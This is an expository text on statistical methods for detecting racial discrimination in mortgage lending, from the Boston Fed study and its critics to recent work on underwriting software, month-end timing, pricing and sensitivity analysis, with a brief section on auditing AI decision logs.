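In American Banker's *Boston Fed's bias study was deeply flawed* (1993), the economist Mark Zandi argued that the study left out important variables. He added four: whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines, whether the file contained information the lender could not verify, whether anyone had co-signed, and the size of the loan. The excess chance of refusal fell from 60 percent to 23 percent. Correcting apparent errors reduced it to 14 percent, and comparing matched applicants reduced it to 3 percent, which was statistically insignificant.

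Browne and Tootell replied that co-signers and loan size made no difference to the result. As the table shows, unverifiable information made only a small difference. The answer about guidelines had a larger effect, but it has a serious defect, discussed below. Zandi's later steps built on the equation that included this answer, so his final figure of 3 percent has the same defect.

Zandi also argued that lenders had good reason to refuse people buying cheap homes, because those homes were losing value fastest. Browne and Tootell disputed his figures and said that cheap homes had fallen less than expensive ones in 1990. A more direct test comes from the original study, where the race coefficient rose when Munnell and colleagues added a separate term for each of more than 500 neighbourhoods.

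David Horne, who had access to notes from examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, asked whether applicants had enough cash to complete the purchase. This is much the same factor as the reserves in the example of the four lenders. The Boston data did include liquid assets, and approved White applicants had a median of $38,000, twice the figure for approved Black and Hispanic applicants. But liquid assets had no significant effect on refusals. Loan officers had told the researchers that they paid little attention to assets because they were hard to verify.

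Glennon and Stengel still found the result odd, because lenders often cite a lack of funds when they refuse a loan. They compared each applicant's liquid assets with the down payment plus two months of housing costs, and again found no significant effect. But the data did not include closing fees, the equity in the applicant's current home or whether a promised gift of money had arrived. If Black and Hispanic applicants ran short of cash more often, the race coefficient would reflect some of the refusals made for that reason. Browne and Tootell's reply does not rule this out.

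Lenders' standards could also be a missing variable, since Black and Hispanic applicants might have gone to stricter lenders. Munnell and colleagues added a separate term for each lender, and the basic result did not change. They also found a racial gap both at the few large lenders that received half of the Black and Hispanic applications and at the smaller lenders that received the rest. In *The Color of Credit* (2002), Ross and Yinger reviewed the study and its critics, reconsidered the differences between lenders, and concluded that the Boston disparities represented discrimination rather than variation in standards that lenders could justify on business grounds.

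### Errors in the data

Stan Liebowitz, partly in work with Ted Day, said that errors in the data accounted for the racial gap. He pointed to approved applicants with negative net worth and to applicants who sought to borrow more than 80 percent of a home's value without applying for mortgage insurance. Browne and Tootell answered that unusual entries can be correct. Lenders had refused 40 percent of those uninsured applications and kept the loans from another 40 percent on their own books, where the usual insurance rule did not apply. Zandi had cited a loan of 946 percent of the home's value as an error, but Browne and Tootell replied that the lender had confirmed the figure and refused the application because of it.

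Horne reported serious errors in 57 percent of the files that the FDIC examiners had read. But the examiners had picked about 100 refused applications that the Boston equation gave less than a 50 percent chance of refusal. Errors are probably more common among such surprising cases than in the data as a whole. Horne also counted some correct entries as errors, such as refusals in which the applicant had turned down a counteroffer. When Browne and Tootell used his corrected data, the gap shrank slightly but remained statistically significant.

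Fannie Mae's research office reached a similar result. It found many inaccurate or unusual entries in the data, but the effect of race persisted when it used only the clean entries, according to American Banker's *Fannie Mae review of Boston Fed study confirms loan bias*.

Random errors in the controls can, however, bias the race coefficient if the controlled factor differs between the groups, so Browne and Tootell went too far when they said that such errors would not normally do so. Suppose an auditor of the invented lender A obtains a column showing who has low reserves, but one entry in ten is wrong at random. Among applicants recorded as having enough reserves, the lender has refused 2.7 percent of Green people and 6.9 percent of Blue people. Among those recorded as having low reserves, it has refused 69 percent of Green people and 86 percent of Blue people. Lender A applies one rule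 to everybody, but Blue applicants do worse at both recorded levels because more of them really have low reserves, and controlling for the inaccurate column removes only part of that difference.

The Boston data probably contained errors of this kind. Glennon and Stengel found that about 3 percent of applicants had recorded housing payments too low even for a loan at 6 percent interest, when market rates were above 10 percent. One approved applicant had a net worth of almost minus $2 million but non-housing debt payments of only $156 a month. Some debt ratios were therefore probably too low, and nobody could correct them without checking the loan files.

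Other critics removed applications that strongly influenced the result. Liebowitz said the gap vanished in one group of single-family home buyers when he dropped six applications. Browne and Tootell pointed out that this group contained only 14 refused Black and Hispanic applicants, and that he had removed almost half of them. The applications that raise the race coefficient most are those of Black and Hispanic people whom lenders refused despite strong files. If lenders did discriminate, these people are the most likely victims, so an auditor needs evidence of an error before dropping their applications.

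### The form of the equation

The original equation treated a rise in the loan-to-value ratio from 50 to 55 percent like a rise from 85 to 90 percent. An underwriter would worry much more about the second, because loans above 80 percent usually need insurance. If Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely than white applicants to be above such a threshold, and the equation leaves it out, the estimated effect of race may include the extra refusals.

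Glennon and Stengel added thresholds for the loan-to-value and debt ratios to the original equation. They also replaced the unemployment rate in the applicant's industry with education and years in the same line of work, and used a different measure of neighbourhood stability. The new equation correctly identified 52 percent of refusals, compared with 41 percent for the original on the same applications. The racial gap narrowed, but a Black or Hispanic applicant was still 49 percent more likely to be refused than an otherwise identical White applicant.

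Glennon and Stengel also fitted separate equations for the two groups, so that each factor could carry a different weight. Differences in the applicants' characteristics explained 56 percent of the gap in refusal rates, leaving 44 percent unexplained. The Boston study also left 44 percent unexplained, or 7.9 of 17.8 percentage points. Glennon and Stengel thought its unexplained share was larger because they had swapped the explained and unexplained parts of its calculation.

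Horne complained that the original equation was hardly better than guessing, because someone who assumed that every applicant was approved would be right 85 percent of the time. That is a poor test, since the equation estimates each applicant's chance of refusal and doesn't sort applicants into approvals and refusals. Browne and Tootell instead grouped applicants by their estimated chance of refusal. In the group between 20 and 30 percent, the equation predicted a refusal rate of 24.4 percent, and the actual rate was 24.5 percent.

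But a good fit cannot rule out a hidden factor. An equation that uses only group membership would predict that lender A refuses 40 percent of Blue applicants and 20 percent of Green ones. Both predictions are exactly right, although the lender does not treat the groups differently.

In *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, a re-analysis from the Federal Reserve Board, Bostic (1996) let the weight of each financial factor vary by race. Lenders were stricter with Black and Hispanic applicants about debt ratios but more lenient about loan-to-value ratios. Overall, a significant racial gap remained among weaker applicants but not among those with higher incomes or no credit problems.

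Bostic concluded that discrimination was not a general phenomenon. He added that it might not explain the gap among weaker applicants either, because the same debt ratio could signal a different risk in each racial group. But if lenders used race to judge that risk, they were committing statistical discrimination, which Bostic notes is illegal. His results also fit the original study's explanation that lenders used their discretion when applicants had imperfect files.

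### Applicants whom an insurer turned down

Private mortgage insurance covers part of a lender's loss if a borrower defaults. Applicants who needed this insurance and could not get it almost never received a loan. Munnell and colleagues controlled for insurers' refusals to avoid blaming lenders for them.

Horne went further and counted some of these applications as approvals, on the grounds that the lender was not at fault. Browne and Tootell accepted that an auditor might leave such cases out, but argued that it was wrong to record them as approved because the applicants had not received their loans. In the original study, leaving them out had barely changed the effect of race.

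Whether to control for the insurer's decision depends on whose conduct the auditor is studying. Mortgage insurers look at much the same information as lenders and can discriminate too. Munnell and colleagues found that insurers refused Black and Hispanic applicants more often than similar White applicants, but the gap became insignificant once they controlled for the neighbourhood's racial make-up. That control could hide discrimination if insurers avoided neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. An audit of the whole process of getting a mortgage should therefore not control for the insurer's decision.

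### Terms that change during the application

Anthony Yezer, Robert Phillips and Robert Trost raised a subtler problem in 1994. An applicant who learns that a refusal is likely may offer a larger down payment, which lowers the loan-to-value ratio. The recorded ratio is then partly a response to the expected decision, but a benchmark test treats it only as an input to that decision. If White applicants have more savings and can increase their down payments more often, the race coefficient may be too high.

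To show how large the error could be, the three economists built artificial data from the Boston figures and set the true effect of race to zero. An ordinary regression on these data still produced a positive and significant race coefficient.

Browne and Tootell doubted that such bargaining was common. Nationally, people who had owned their home for less than two years had a median of only $1,036 in liquid assets, so few buyers seemed able to afford a larger down payment. An applicant who expected trouble and saved more before applying would cause no bias, because the ratio would be set before the decision.

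They also tried a standard remedy, *instrumental variables*. They replaced the recorded loan-to-value ratio with a prediction from income, potential work experience and the other controls, which should remove any change made in response to the lender. The race coefficient rose, but this is weak evidence. The same regression implied that a higher loan-to-value ratio made refusal less likely, and that estimate was too imprecise to be useful. In a more convincing check, they fixed the effect of the loan-to-value ratio at values well above and well below their original estimate, and the race coefficient hardly changed.

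Even if bargaining was common, it would not necessarily rule out discrimination by lenders. Loan officers may have coached White applicants more, which the Boston study could not detect because it began with the final application. Controlling for the stronger applications that resulted would then hide the effect of that coaching.

### A control that the lender filled in after deciding

The same problem is more serious for the answer about credit guidelines. The survey asked lenders, "Did the applicants' credit history meet your loan policy guidelines for approval?" They answered yes for 91 percent of White applicants and 75 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants. Controlling for this answer reduced the race coefficient from 0.62 to 0.47, and several critics argued that the original study should have controlled for it.

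Lenders reported whether an applicant's credit history had met their guidelines months after the decision, when they already knew whether they had approved the loan. Browne and Tootell found that some refused applicants had almost no credit problems in the detailed records, yet their lenders said that they had failed the guidelines. To test what the lenders' answers measured, they tried to predict them from the other data. Race helped to predict the answers, and so did debt and loan-to-value ratios, although neither ratio is part of a credit history. Many lenders seem to have judged whether the whole application was good enough, rather than the credit history alone.

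A lender's own record of who met its guidelines can hide discrimination from a benchmark test. Suppose an auditor who can see reserves finds that Lender C refused 200 of its 800 qualified Blue applicants, or 25 percent, and none of its 800 qualified Green applicants. The lender then adds a column for "met guidelines" and enters "no" for everyone it refused and "yes" for everyone it approved. The column matches the lender's decision for every applicant in both groups, so an auditor who controls for it finds no gap.

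If the lender enters "no" for only 100 of the 200, the other 100 are among 700 Blue people with a "yes", and the gap among people who met the guidelines is 14 points. The lender's conduct has not changed, but the drop from 25 to 14 points makes it look as if credit quality explained part of the gap.

The answer can also mislead even when the lender gives it honestly. Guidelines leave room for judgement, and the lender may discriminate when making that judgement. Fannie Mae's researchers gave the example of a lender that considers a White applicant with some late payments creditworthy, but not a similar Black applicant. Controlling for the lender's assessment would then remove the difference that the auditor wants to measure.

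Still, the variable may contain some real information. Glennon and Stengel noted that lenders did not answer "no" for every applicant they refused, and suspected that most gave that answer when credit history was the reason. The detailed credit codes were also fairly coarse. Leaving the variable out may therefore leave a hidden factor in the race coefficient, while including it removes some of the discrimination from that coefficient. Researchers cannot separate the two effects with the Boston data. A better survey would have asked someone who knew neither the applicant's race nor the decision to compare the credit record with the written guidelines.

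Glennon and Stengel tried dozens of equations, and only one made the race coefficient insignificant. It included the answer about guidelines and a special term for Black and Hispanic applicants whose files contained unverifiable information. But that term also measures a racial difference, so the equation had moved part of the gap from the race coefficient to that term. Among applicants with unverifiable information, lenders refused 41 of 50 Black and Hispanic people and 24 of 50 White people. Glennon and Stengel gave the Boston study a "qualified yes", because only the original loan files could settle the remaining doubts about the data.

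### The same problem in AI decision logs

An auditor of an AI system may have a log with many more columns than the Boston survey, some of them possibly filled in after the decision. A lending system might attach a reason code such as "insufficient credit history" to each refusal. A hiring tool built on a language model might recommend rejecting someone and then write an explanation or a suitability score. These fields look like facts about the applicant, but like the "met guidelines" column, they may reflect the decision itself. If reason codes exist only for refusals, controlling for them will remove any gap in approval rates.

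The auditor should therefore find out when the system wrote each field, and whether the entry would have been different if the decision had gone the other way. The auditor can also use Browne and Tootell's check, which is to try to predict the field from group membership and the facts recorded earlier. If group membership still helps predict the field given those facts, the field may contain part of the discrimination, although a hidden factor could produce the same pattern.

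Controlling for a score can also mislead, even if the score was written before the decision. If a model's score determines who is approved, controlling for it tests only whether the cut-off is the same for both groups, not whether the model gave Blue applicants lower scores because they were Blue. To test the model, the auditor has to control for its inputs.

Even carefully chosen controls do not account for a factor that nobody recorded. Without the reserves column, the benchmark test shows the same 20-point gap at all four invented lenders, although only B and C treat Blue applicants differently.

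## Testing whether hidden factors explain the remaining gap

An auditor who cannot get data on a hidden factor can sometimes find indirect evidence of it in other data. Mortgage lending researchers have looked for such evidence in the recommendations of race-blind software, loan closing dates, and the prices of loans that leave the lender with little credit risk.

### Race-blind software as a gauge

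Underwriting software uses some factors that HMDA data leave out, such as reserves, but it cannot use race. Bhutta and colleagues therefore used its recommendations to test whether hidden factors differ between groups. If the software recommends approval less often for Black applicants than for White applicants with the same recorded characteristics, race cannot be the direct cause, so the groups must differ in something that the software uses but the auditor's data lack.

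The researchers began with nearly 15 million applications from 2018 and 2019 and kept almost 9 million. These were all for 30-year fixed-rate loans within the size limits of the government-backed programmes, and each had a recommendation from one of the three main systems. The table gives the gaps in percentage points relative to White applicants.

| Gap | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
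| Lenders' refusals, no controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders' refusals, controlling for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders' refusals, controlling for the recommendation and the recorded factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software's negative recommendations, no controls | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Software's negative recommendations, controlling for the recorded factors | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

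The controls were much finer than in the Boston study. Most credit scores were grouped into 10-point bands, and the equation had a separate term for every combination of bands for the score and the two ratios, so it could account for sharp thresholds. The remaining gap for Black applicants was 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 in Boston. If hidden factors contributed nothing to this gap, lenders refused roughly 13,500 Black applicants in two years because of their race.

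The bottom row suggests that hidden factors contributed to the gap. The software was 1.5 points more likely to give a negative recommendation to Black applicants than to White applicants with the same recorded factors. Some of this could come from differences within the bands, since scores of 681 and 689 count the same, but such small differences are unlikely to explain much of it.

The 2.0-point gap already allows for the software's recommendation, so subtracting 1.5 from it does not leave half a point of discrimination. Without that control the gap is 2.4 points, so the recommendation accounts for only 0.4 points beyond the other factors. But a yes-or-no recommendation carries little detail. If the software passes applicants with two months of reserves and a lender wants six, two people with the same recommendation can still differ in a way that matters to the lender. In the notation of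 the omitted-variable formula, the gauge shows which group has more of U, but not how large δ is for lenders.

The software's recommendation also depends on the information people enter. If a loan officer takes less care with a Black applicant's file and leaves out a savings account, race-blind software will rate the applicant as if those savings didn't exist. Bhutta and colleagues tested for something similar by comparing the incomes that borrowers reported in a survey with the incomes that lenders had recorded. They found no sign that lenders understated the incomes of Black, Hispanic or Asian borrowers more often. But the survey covered only people who had obtained a mortgage, and an incomplete file does the most harm to people who didn't get one.

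Both the software's unexplained gap and the lenders' excess denials of Black applicants were largest at low credit scores. An auditor would expect this pattern if hidden risks were greater among those applicants. The pattern also fits the Boston researchers' explanation that lenders use their discretion when files are imperfect.

### Strict and lenient lenders

Bhutta and colleagues next asked whether lenders had tougher standards for hidden factors than the software did. If they did, and Black applicants fell short of those standards more often, the strictest lenders should have the largest excess denials.

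They measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by how often it refused White applicants, after accounting for the recorded factors. Because they used only White applicants, unfair treatment of other groups could not affect the measure. They then estimated each lender's excess denials, allowing lenders to weigh credit scores and the two ratios differently.

Stricter lenders did have larger excess denials. The correlation between strictness and excess denials was 0.65 for Asian applicants, 0.63 for Black applicants and 0.5 for Hispanic applicants, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The strictest third of lenders denied Black applicants 3.8 percentage points more often than comparable White applicants, while the most lenient third denied them 0.7 points more often.

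The evidence suggests that strict lenders did not attract weaker applicants. Black applicants at strict lenders had an average credit score of 685, compared with 675 at lenient ones, and the software's unexplained racial gap was about the same at both. Stricter lenders also had fewer borrowers who fell 60 days behind within a year, even among loans with similar recorded factors, which suggests that they screened for real risks missing from HMDA data. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, Bhutta and colleagues conclude that hidden factors explain at least part of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 points.

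But a double standard can produce the same correlation. Lenders A and B in the invented examples both refuse 20 percent of Green applicants and 40 percent of Blue applicants, but A applies one reserves rule to everyone and B has a double standard. Moving from a lender that approves everyone to either A or B raises strictness from 0 to 20 percent and excess denials from 0 to 20 points. Both would also have fewer defaults than the lender that approves everyone, so loan performance would not show which one has the double standard.

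Real lenders could produce this pattern if the stricter ones also give their underwriters more discretion. A lender that approves nearly everyone the software recommends leaves its underwriters little to decide. A lender that asks for more documents and explanations will refuse more people in every group, and its underwriters will have more chances to excuse one applicant's flaw and not another's. Bhutta and colleagues did not have data on each lender's loan performance by race, so they could not check whether the strict lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard.

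The results for Hispanic and Asian applicants make this alternative harder to dismiss. The software had almost no unexplained gap for either group, yet lenders refused both groups more often than comparable White applicants. The correlation with strictness was also as high for Asian applicants as for Black applicants. If hidden factors explain the higher refusal rates, the software must not consider them.

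### The reasons lenders give

The reasons lenders give for denials suggest some possible hidden factors. Since 2018, lenders have had to report at least one reason for every denial. Bhutta and colleagues found that "verification" and "incomplete application" accounted for a substantial share of excess denials, especially for Hispanic and Asian applicants. These problems mostly arise after the software has made its recommendation, so a measure based on that recommendation would miss them.

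Both applicants and lenders affect whether a file is complete, because loan officers help applicants assemble the documents. In the borrower survey, 21 percent of all borrowers said that processing delays had forced them to redo paperwork, and Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely to say so than similar White borrowers. Asian borrowers did not report significantly more delays, but they were 11 points less likely to be very satisfied with their lender. If a loan officer follows up on a White applicant's missing pay stub but lets an Asian applicant's file lapse, the lender can truthfully give "incomplete application" as the reason for refusing the Asian applicant, even though it treated the two unequally.

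Lenders also attributed many of the excess denials of Black applicants to credit history or debt-to-income ratios, even though the regression already controlled closely for credit scores and those ratios. This could have an innocent explanation, since a credit score does not capture everything in a credit history. Even so, Bhutta and colleagues suggest that regulators look more closely at lenders that cite credit history more often for Black applicants than for White applicants with identical scores.

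The researchers also looked for larger gaps where prejudice should have more influence, but found none that clearly pointed to it. Excess denials of Black applicants were about 2 points higher at online "fintech" lenders, which automate more of the process, than at other lenders. Excess denials were no higher in counties where a few large lenders dominated. They were slightly higher in areas where people made more racist Google searches, but so was the software's unexplained gap. These results are some evidence against personal hostility as the main cause. They are weaker evidence against unequal help with paperwork, which need not involve hostility and could happen at any kind of lender.

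Hidden risk probably explains some of the 2-point gap for Black applicants, but the cause of the gap for Hispanic and Asian applicants is still unclear. Disparate treatment could also account for more than 2 points, because unequal help may already have affected the recorded factors.

### Gaps that change within the month

Another approach tries to cancel out the hidden factors instead of measuring them. People who apply for mortgages early in a month have much the same reserves and job histories as those who apply late in the month. If the racial gap changes between the first week and the last, racial differences in reserves that stay constant over the month cannot explain the change.

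Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2021) built a test on this idea in *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*. Loan officers usually earn commission on the loans they close. They often have monthly targets too, and may lose their jobs if they repeatedly miss them. The researchers reasoned that an officer who prefers White applicants can act on that preference early in the month, but would risk missing the target by doing so near the deadline.

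In the omitted-variable formula, the gap b that an auditor finds is β plus a bias, which is δ multiplied by the difference in U between the groups. If δ and that difference are the same in both weeks, the bias disappears when the auditor subtracts one week's gap from the other's:

b(first week) − b(last week) = β(first week) − β(last week)

The auditor learns how much discrimination changed without observing U. If officers still discriminate in the last week, the change understates how much they discriminated in the first week.

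The 2021 paper applied this to applications from 1994 to 2018. The number of applications and the share from Black applicants hardly varied over the month, but the gap in approvals narrowed by 3.4 points between the first week and the last. A conventional benchmark test on the same data gave a gap of 6.8 points, so the researchers attributed at least half of it to bias. They calculated that lenders would have approved about 1.4 million more applications from Black applicants over the period if the gap had always been as small as on the last day of the month. In an earlier draft, Giacoletti and colleagues also argued that the change must come from officers' preferences and not from their beliefs about risk, because officers have the same information about applicants all month. The Philadelphia Fed's *Do Loan Officers Discriminate?* accordingly presented the work as a test for taste-based discrimination.

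The same researchers have since formally replaced the 2021 paper with *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026), which makes a different claim. It uses data from 2018 to 2022 that include credit scores and the software's recommendations. After controls, lenders approved Black applicants at a rate 2.4 percentage points lower than other applicants in the first week of the month, and the gap fell to about zero in the last week. The paper attributes this narrowing to deadlines and job incentives and does not present it as an estimate of discrimination.

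The newer data support the idea that constant hidden factors cancel. Using only the older controls, Giacoletti and colleagues found a first-week gap of 8.9 points, which narrowed by 3.4 points over the month. When they added credit scores and the two ratios, the first-week gap fell to 3.0 points, but it still narrowed by 2.7 points. The factors missing from the earlier data had greatly inflated the gap but had much less effect on how much it narrowed.

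Officers' incentives also seem to affect the narrowing. It was up to 1 point larger for officers who had closed fewer loans than most of their colleagues in the previous month, and about 1 point larger at lenders where officers were more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. One sample contract requires an officer to close at least three loans, or $600,000 worth, every month.

However, a deadline can change δ as well as β. Suppose that 30 percent of Blue files and 20 percent of Green files have a paperwork problem. Early in the month, officers let 24 percent of the problem files fail, whoever the applicant is. Blue applicants then lose 7.2 percent of their applications and Green applicants lose 4.8 percent, a gap of 2.4 points. In the last week, officers fix every problem because they need the loans, and the gap vanishes. This drop is exactly as large as the one in the real data,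 although no officer treated two people with the same file differently because of race.

This is close to the explanation that Giacoletti and colleagues now favour. In their analysis of the borrower survey, Black borrowers were more likely to have had to correct credit errors, refile paperwork or get a second appraisal, so they had more to gain when officers worked harder. Letting problem files fail early in the month might still have an unjustified disparate impact, and lenders may have caused some of the problems. But the change over the month does not measure disparate treatment unless the auditor can show that officers handled hidden problems the same way all month.

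The gap of zero is itself puzzling. If Black applicants are weaker on hidden factors, as the software's recommendations suggest, a lender that treats everyone alike should refuse them slightly more often every week. Perhaps those factors stop mattering at the end of the month, or lenders favour Black applicants then. The dates in the data may also distort the comparison.

### Closing dates and approval dates

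HMDA data give the date a lender refused an application. For a successful application, they give the date the loan closed, not the earlier date an underwriter approved it. Giacoletti and colleagues define a day's approval rate as the number of loans that closed that day, divided by those loans plus that day's refusals. A delay between approval and closing therefore means that a successful application counts toward a later day's approval rate, while the dates of refusals don't change.

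A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. For each group, a lender receives 100 applications, approves 80 and refuses 20. The refusals and the Green closings are spread evenly across the month, but 10 Blue closings are delayed from the first half to the second.

| Group | First half: closed / refused | Apparent approval rate | Second half: closed / refused | Apparent approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
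| Green | 40 / 10 | 80% | 40 / 10 | 80% |
| Blue | 30 / 10 | 75% | 50 / 10 | 83% |

A 5-point gap against Blue applicants turns into a 3-point gap in their favour, even though the lender's decisions stay the same. Such delays are plausible, since Giacoletti and colleagues found in the borrower survey that Black borrowers were 7 points more likely than comparable borrowers to have had their closing delayed.

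Giacoletti and colleagues reply that approval usually comes only a few days before closing, and that their comparison uses whole weeks. In the 2021 version, they also controlled for how long each application took, which made little difference to the result.

The 2026 paper examines whether borrowers choose to close late. Closing at the end of the month rather than the start reduces the interest a borrower owes up front, with a median saving of about $460. Borrowers with more to save tended to close later, but Black borrowers responded no more strongly than others. The gap also narrowed by 2.1 points for refinancing, where borrowers don't have to time a move. Using the economist Emily Oster's bounding method, the researchers estimate that unrecorded borrower preferences could explain at most about half of the narrowing.

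These checks deal well with borrowers who prefer a late closing, but less well with delays that borrowers did not choose, which the survey suggests Black borrowers face more often. The researchers also point out that the Black share of closed loans is 5 to 7 percent higher in the last week of the month than in the first, to show that the result is more than a side effect of higher volume. But delayed closings would also raise that share. In the invented example, it rises from 43 percent in the first half of the month to 56 percent in the second.

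Lenders know when they cleared each loan for closing, so an auditor with access to their files could repeat the test using the approval date, which would resolve much of this uncertainty. Auditors need the same care with any automated system whose log records when a case was completed rather than when the system decided it.

### Loans whose credit risk falls on someone else

A hidden factor causes no bias if the lender has no reason to act on it. Loan pricing comes close to this. When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the buyer takes on the risk of default in return for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio. The lender pays the same fee for two borrowers with the same score and ratio. One may have much smaller reserves, but the lender will not normally bear the loss if that borrower defaults. If the omitted-variable formula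 is applied to interest rates instead of refusals, δ should therefore be close to zero for any factor that matters only because it predicts default.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this setting to look for racial differences in interest rates and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers with equivalent risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. Fintech lenders had similar disparities on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In their 2019 working paper, they put the difference at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for home purchases and 3.6 for refinancing, and the total cost at $765 million. On a $250,000 loan, 7.9 basis points come to about $200 in the first year. In a still earlier draft, they compared a difference of this size to 14 percent of a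 lender's average profit on a loan.

Their definition of discrimination is broader than disparate treatment. They count any price difference that creditworthiness does not justify, building on how courts have interpreted the business-necessity defence. A lender that charges more in neighbourhoods where people rarely compare offers would discriminate by this definition, even if it charged everyone within a neighbourhood the same price. Bhutta and colleagues therefore classify the work as a study of disparate impact.

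Some hidden factors remain in this setting. A lender may have to buy back a loan if the paperwork is defective, so it still has some stake in the borrower's risk. The value of a loan also depends on how soon the borrower refinances, which differs by race. The main objection, however, concerns the borrower's choices.

### Trading upfront fees for a lower rate

The price of a US mortgage includes both the interest rate and upfront fees. Borrowers can often pay an extra fee at closing, known as discount points, to get a lower rate. They can also accept a higher rate in return for help with closing costs. Suppose a lender offers everyone the same two options: 4 percent with no fee, or 3.75 percent with a fee of 1 percent of the loan. If 60 percent of Green borrowers and 30 percent of Blue borrowers pay the fee, the average rate is 3.85 percent for Green borrowers and 3.925 percent for Blue borrowers.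 This gap of 7.5 basis points is almost as large as the one in the 2019 working paper, even though the lender made everyone the same offer.

Reserves are therefore a hidden factor again, because they affect whether a borrower can afford the fee, even though they may not affect the lender's cost. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) tested this in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, using government-insured loans for which they knew the rate, the discount points and the other fees. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates, but that differences in discount points offset the higher rates. All groups appeared to be offered the same combinations of rates and points, and to choose different ones.

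Comparing average rates and average fees together can still mislead an auditor. For example, the invented menu could have a third option, a rate of 3.6 percent with a fee of 2 percent. If every Green borrower takes the middle option, they pay an average fee of 1 percent and an average rate of 3.75 percent. If half of the Blue borrowers take the option with the lowest fee and half take the one with the highest, their average fee is also 1 percent, but their average rate is 3.8 percent. Blue borrowers then seem to get a worse deal, even though both groups have the same menu. In *Testing for Discrimination in Menus*, Willen and Zhang (2023) address this problem by comparing the menus that borrowers face instead of the average prices they pay.

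Bhutta and colleagues found only small price differences in the more recent HMDA data. Before controls for risk, rates were 10 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers, and 12 basis points higher for Hispanic borrowers. After controls, the differences fell to 1 and 2 basis points, or about $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Upfront fees were also higher, by $50 for Black borrowers and $100 for Hispanic borrowers on a $250,000 loan. A simple preference for higher rates in exchange for lower fees cannot explain why both were higher, although a mixture of choices like the one in the three-option example could.

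A lender can treat borrowers unequally even if it offers everyone the same menu. If a loan officer explained the low-rate option carefully to Green borrowers but barely mentioned it to Blue borrowers, the menu would look fair, but Blue borrowers would still pay more.

### Analyses without credit scores

All of these tests start from a gap that remains after the auditor has controlled for credit scores. Many well-known estimates cannot control for the scores because the public HMDA data omit them. *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, is the best-known example. It used the 2019 data and controlled for 17 factors, including income and the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios. It reported that lenders were 80 percent more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar White applicants. Lenders' trade associations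 objected that the analysis left out credit scores.

Academic estimates that don't account for credit scores are also large. In their 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues concluded that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million Black and Hispanic applications from 2009 to 2015. Bhutta and colleagues note that the published version found a gap in refusals of 7 to 10 percentage points without controlling for credit scores and other key underwriting factors. The guarantee that helps with pricing is less useful for studying refusals, because a lender deciding whether to approve an application must also check whether it meets the buyer's rules.

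The confidential data show how much the missing score matters. Bhutta and colleagues added controls in stages to a sample that included applications without a software recommendation.

| Controls | Black–White gap in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Fields available before 2018 | 8.4 |
| Those fields and the credit score | 5.0 |
| As above, with detailed combinations of score, loan-to-value and debt-to-income | 3.2 |
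| As above, with a separate term for each lender | 2.7 |

The credit score alone removed 3.4 points. The table can't directly correct The Markup's figure, because The Markup already had the two ratios and studied a narrower set of loans. But it does make it hard to attribute a gap as large as 80 percent mainly to disparate treatment. In the main sample of Bhutta and colleagues, lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants. The 2-point excess implies that they would have refused about 16 percent if the applicants had been White, a relative difference of about 13 percent.

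Newsrooms and most academics cannot run this comparison, but they can use the public data to find lenders with unusually large gaps. A regulator with the full records could then examine those lenders.

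## Calculating how strong a hidden factor would have to be

An auditor who can't measure a hidden factor or rule it out can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the gap. This is called a *sensitivity analysis*. It replaces the vague objection that something hidden might explain the gap with numbers that people can compare with what they know about lending, though it can't show whether such a factor exists.

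The omitted-variable formula already contains the simplest version. At the invented lender A, low reserves decide every refusal and are 20 percentage points more common among Blue applicants, so they account for the whole 20-point gap. Weaker factors would explain less:

| How much the factor raises the chance of refusal | How much more common it is among Blue applicants | Gap it explains | Gap left over |
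|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
| 50 points | 40 points | 20 points | 0 |
| 50 points | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 20 points | 20 points | 4 points | 16 points |

No factor can raise the chance of refusal by more than 100 points, so one that explains the full gap must be at least 20 points more common among Blue applicants. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) traces this kind of reasoning to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. They asked how strong a hidden trait's links to smoking and to lung cancer would have to be to explain why smokers got the disease more often.

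Small gaps are much easier to explain with a hidden factor. Bhutta and colleagues found an excess denial rate of 2 percentage points for Black applicants. A factor that raised the chance of denial by 20 percentage points and was 10 percentage points more common among Black applicants would account for all of it.

### Rosenbaum's bounds

In the 1980s, the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a method that suits matched pairs. The auditor pairs each Blue applicant with a Green applicant who has the same recorded factors, then keeps only the pairs in which the lender refused exactly one person. If the lender treats the groups alike and no hidden factor differs between them, the refused person should be Blue in about half of these pairs.

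A hidden factor can upset that balance. Rosenbaum's number Γ (gamma) limits how much: two people with the same recorded factors may differ in their odds of being Blue by at most a factor of Γ. A lender that treats the groups alike would then be expected to refuse the Blue person in no more than this share of the pairs:

Γ / (1 + Γ)

The limit on the share is a half when Γ is 1 and two-thirds when Γ is 2. The auditor raises Γ until the limit reaches the share observed in the data.

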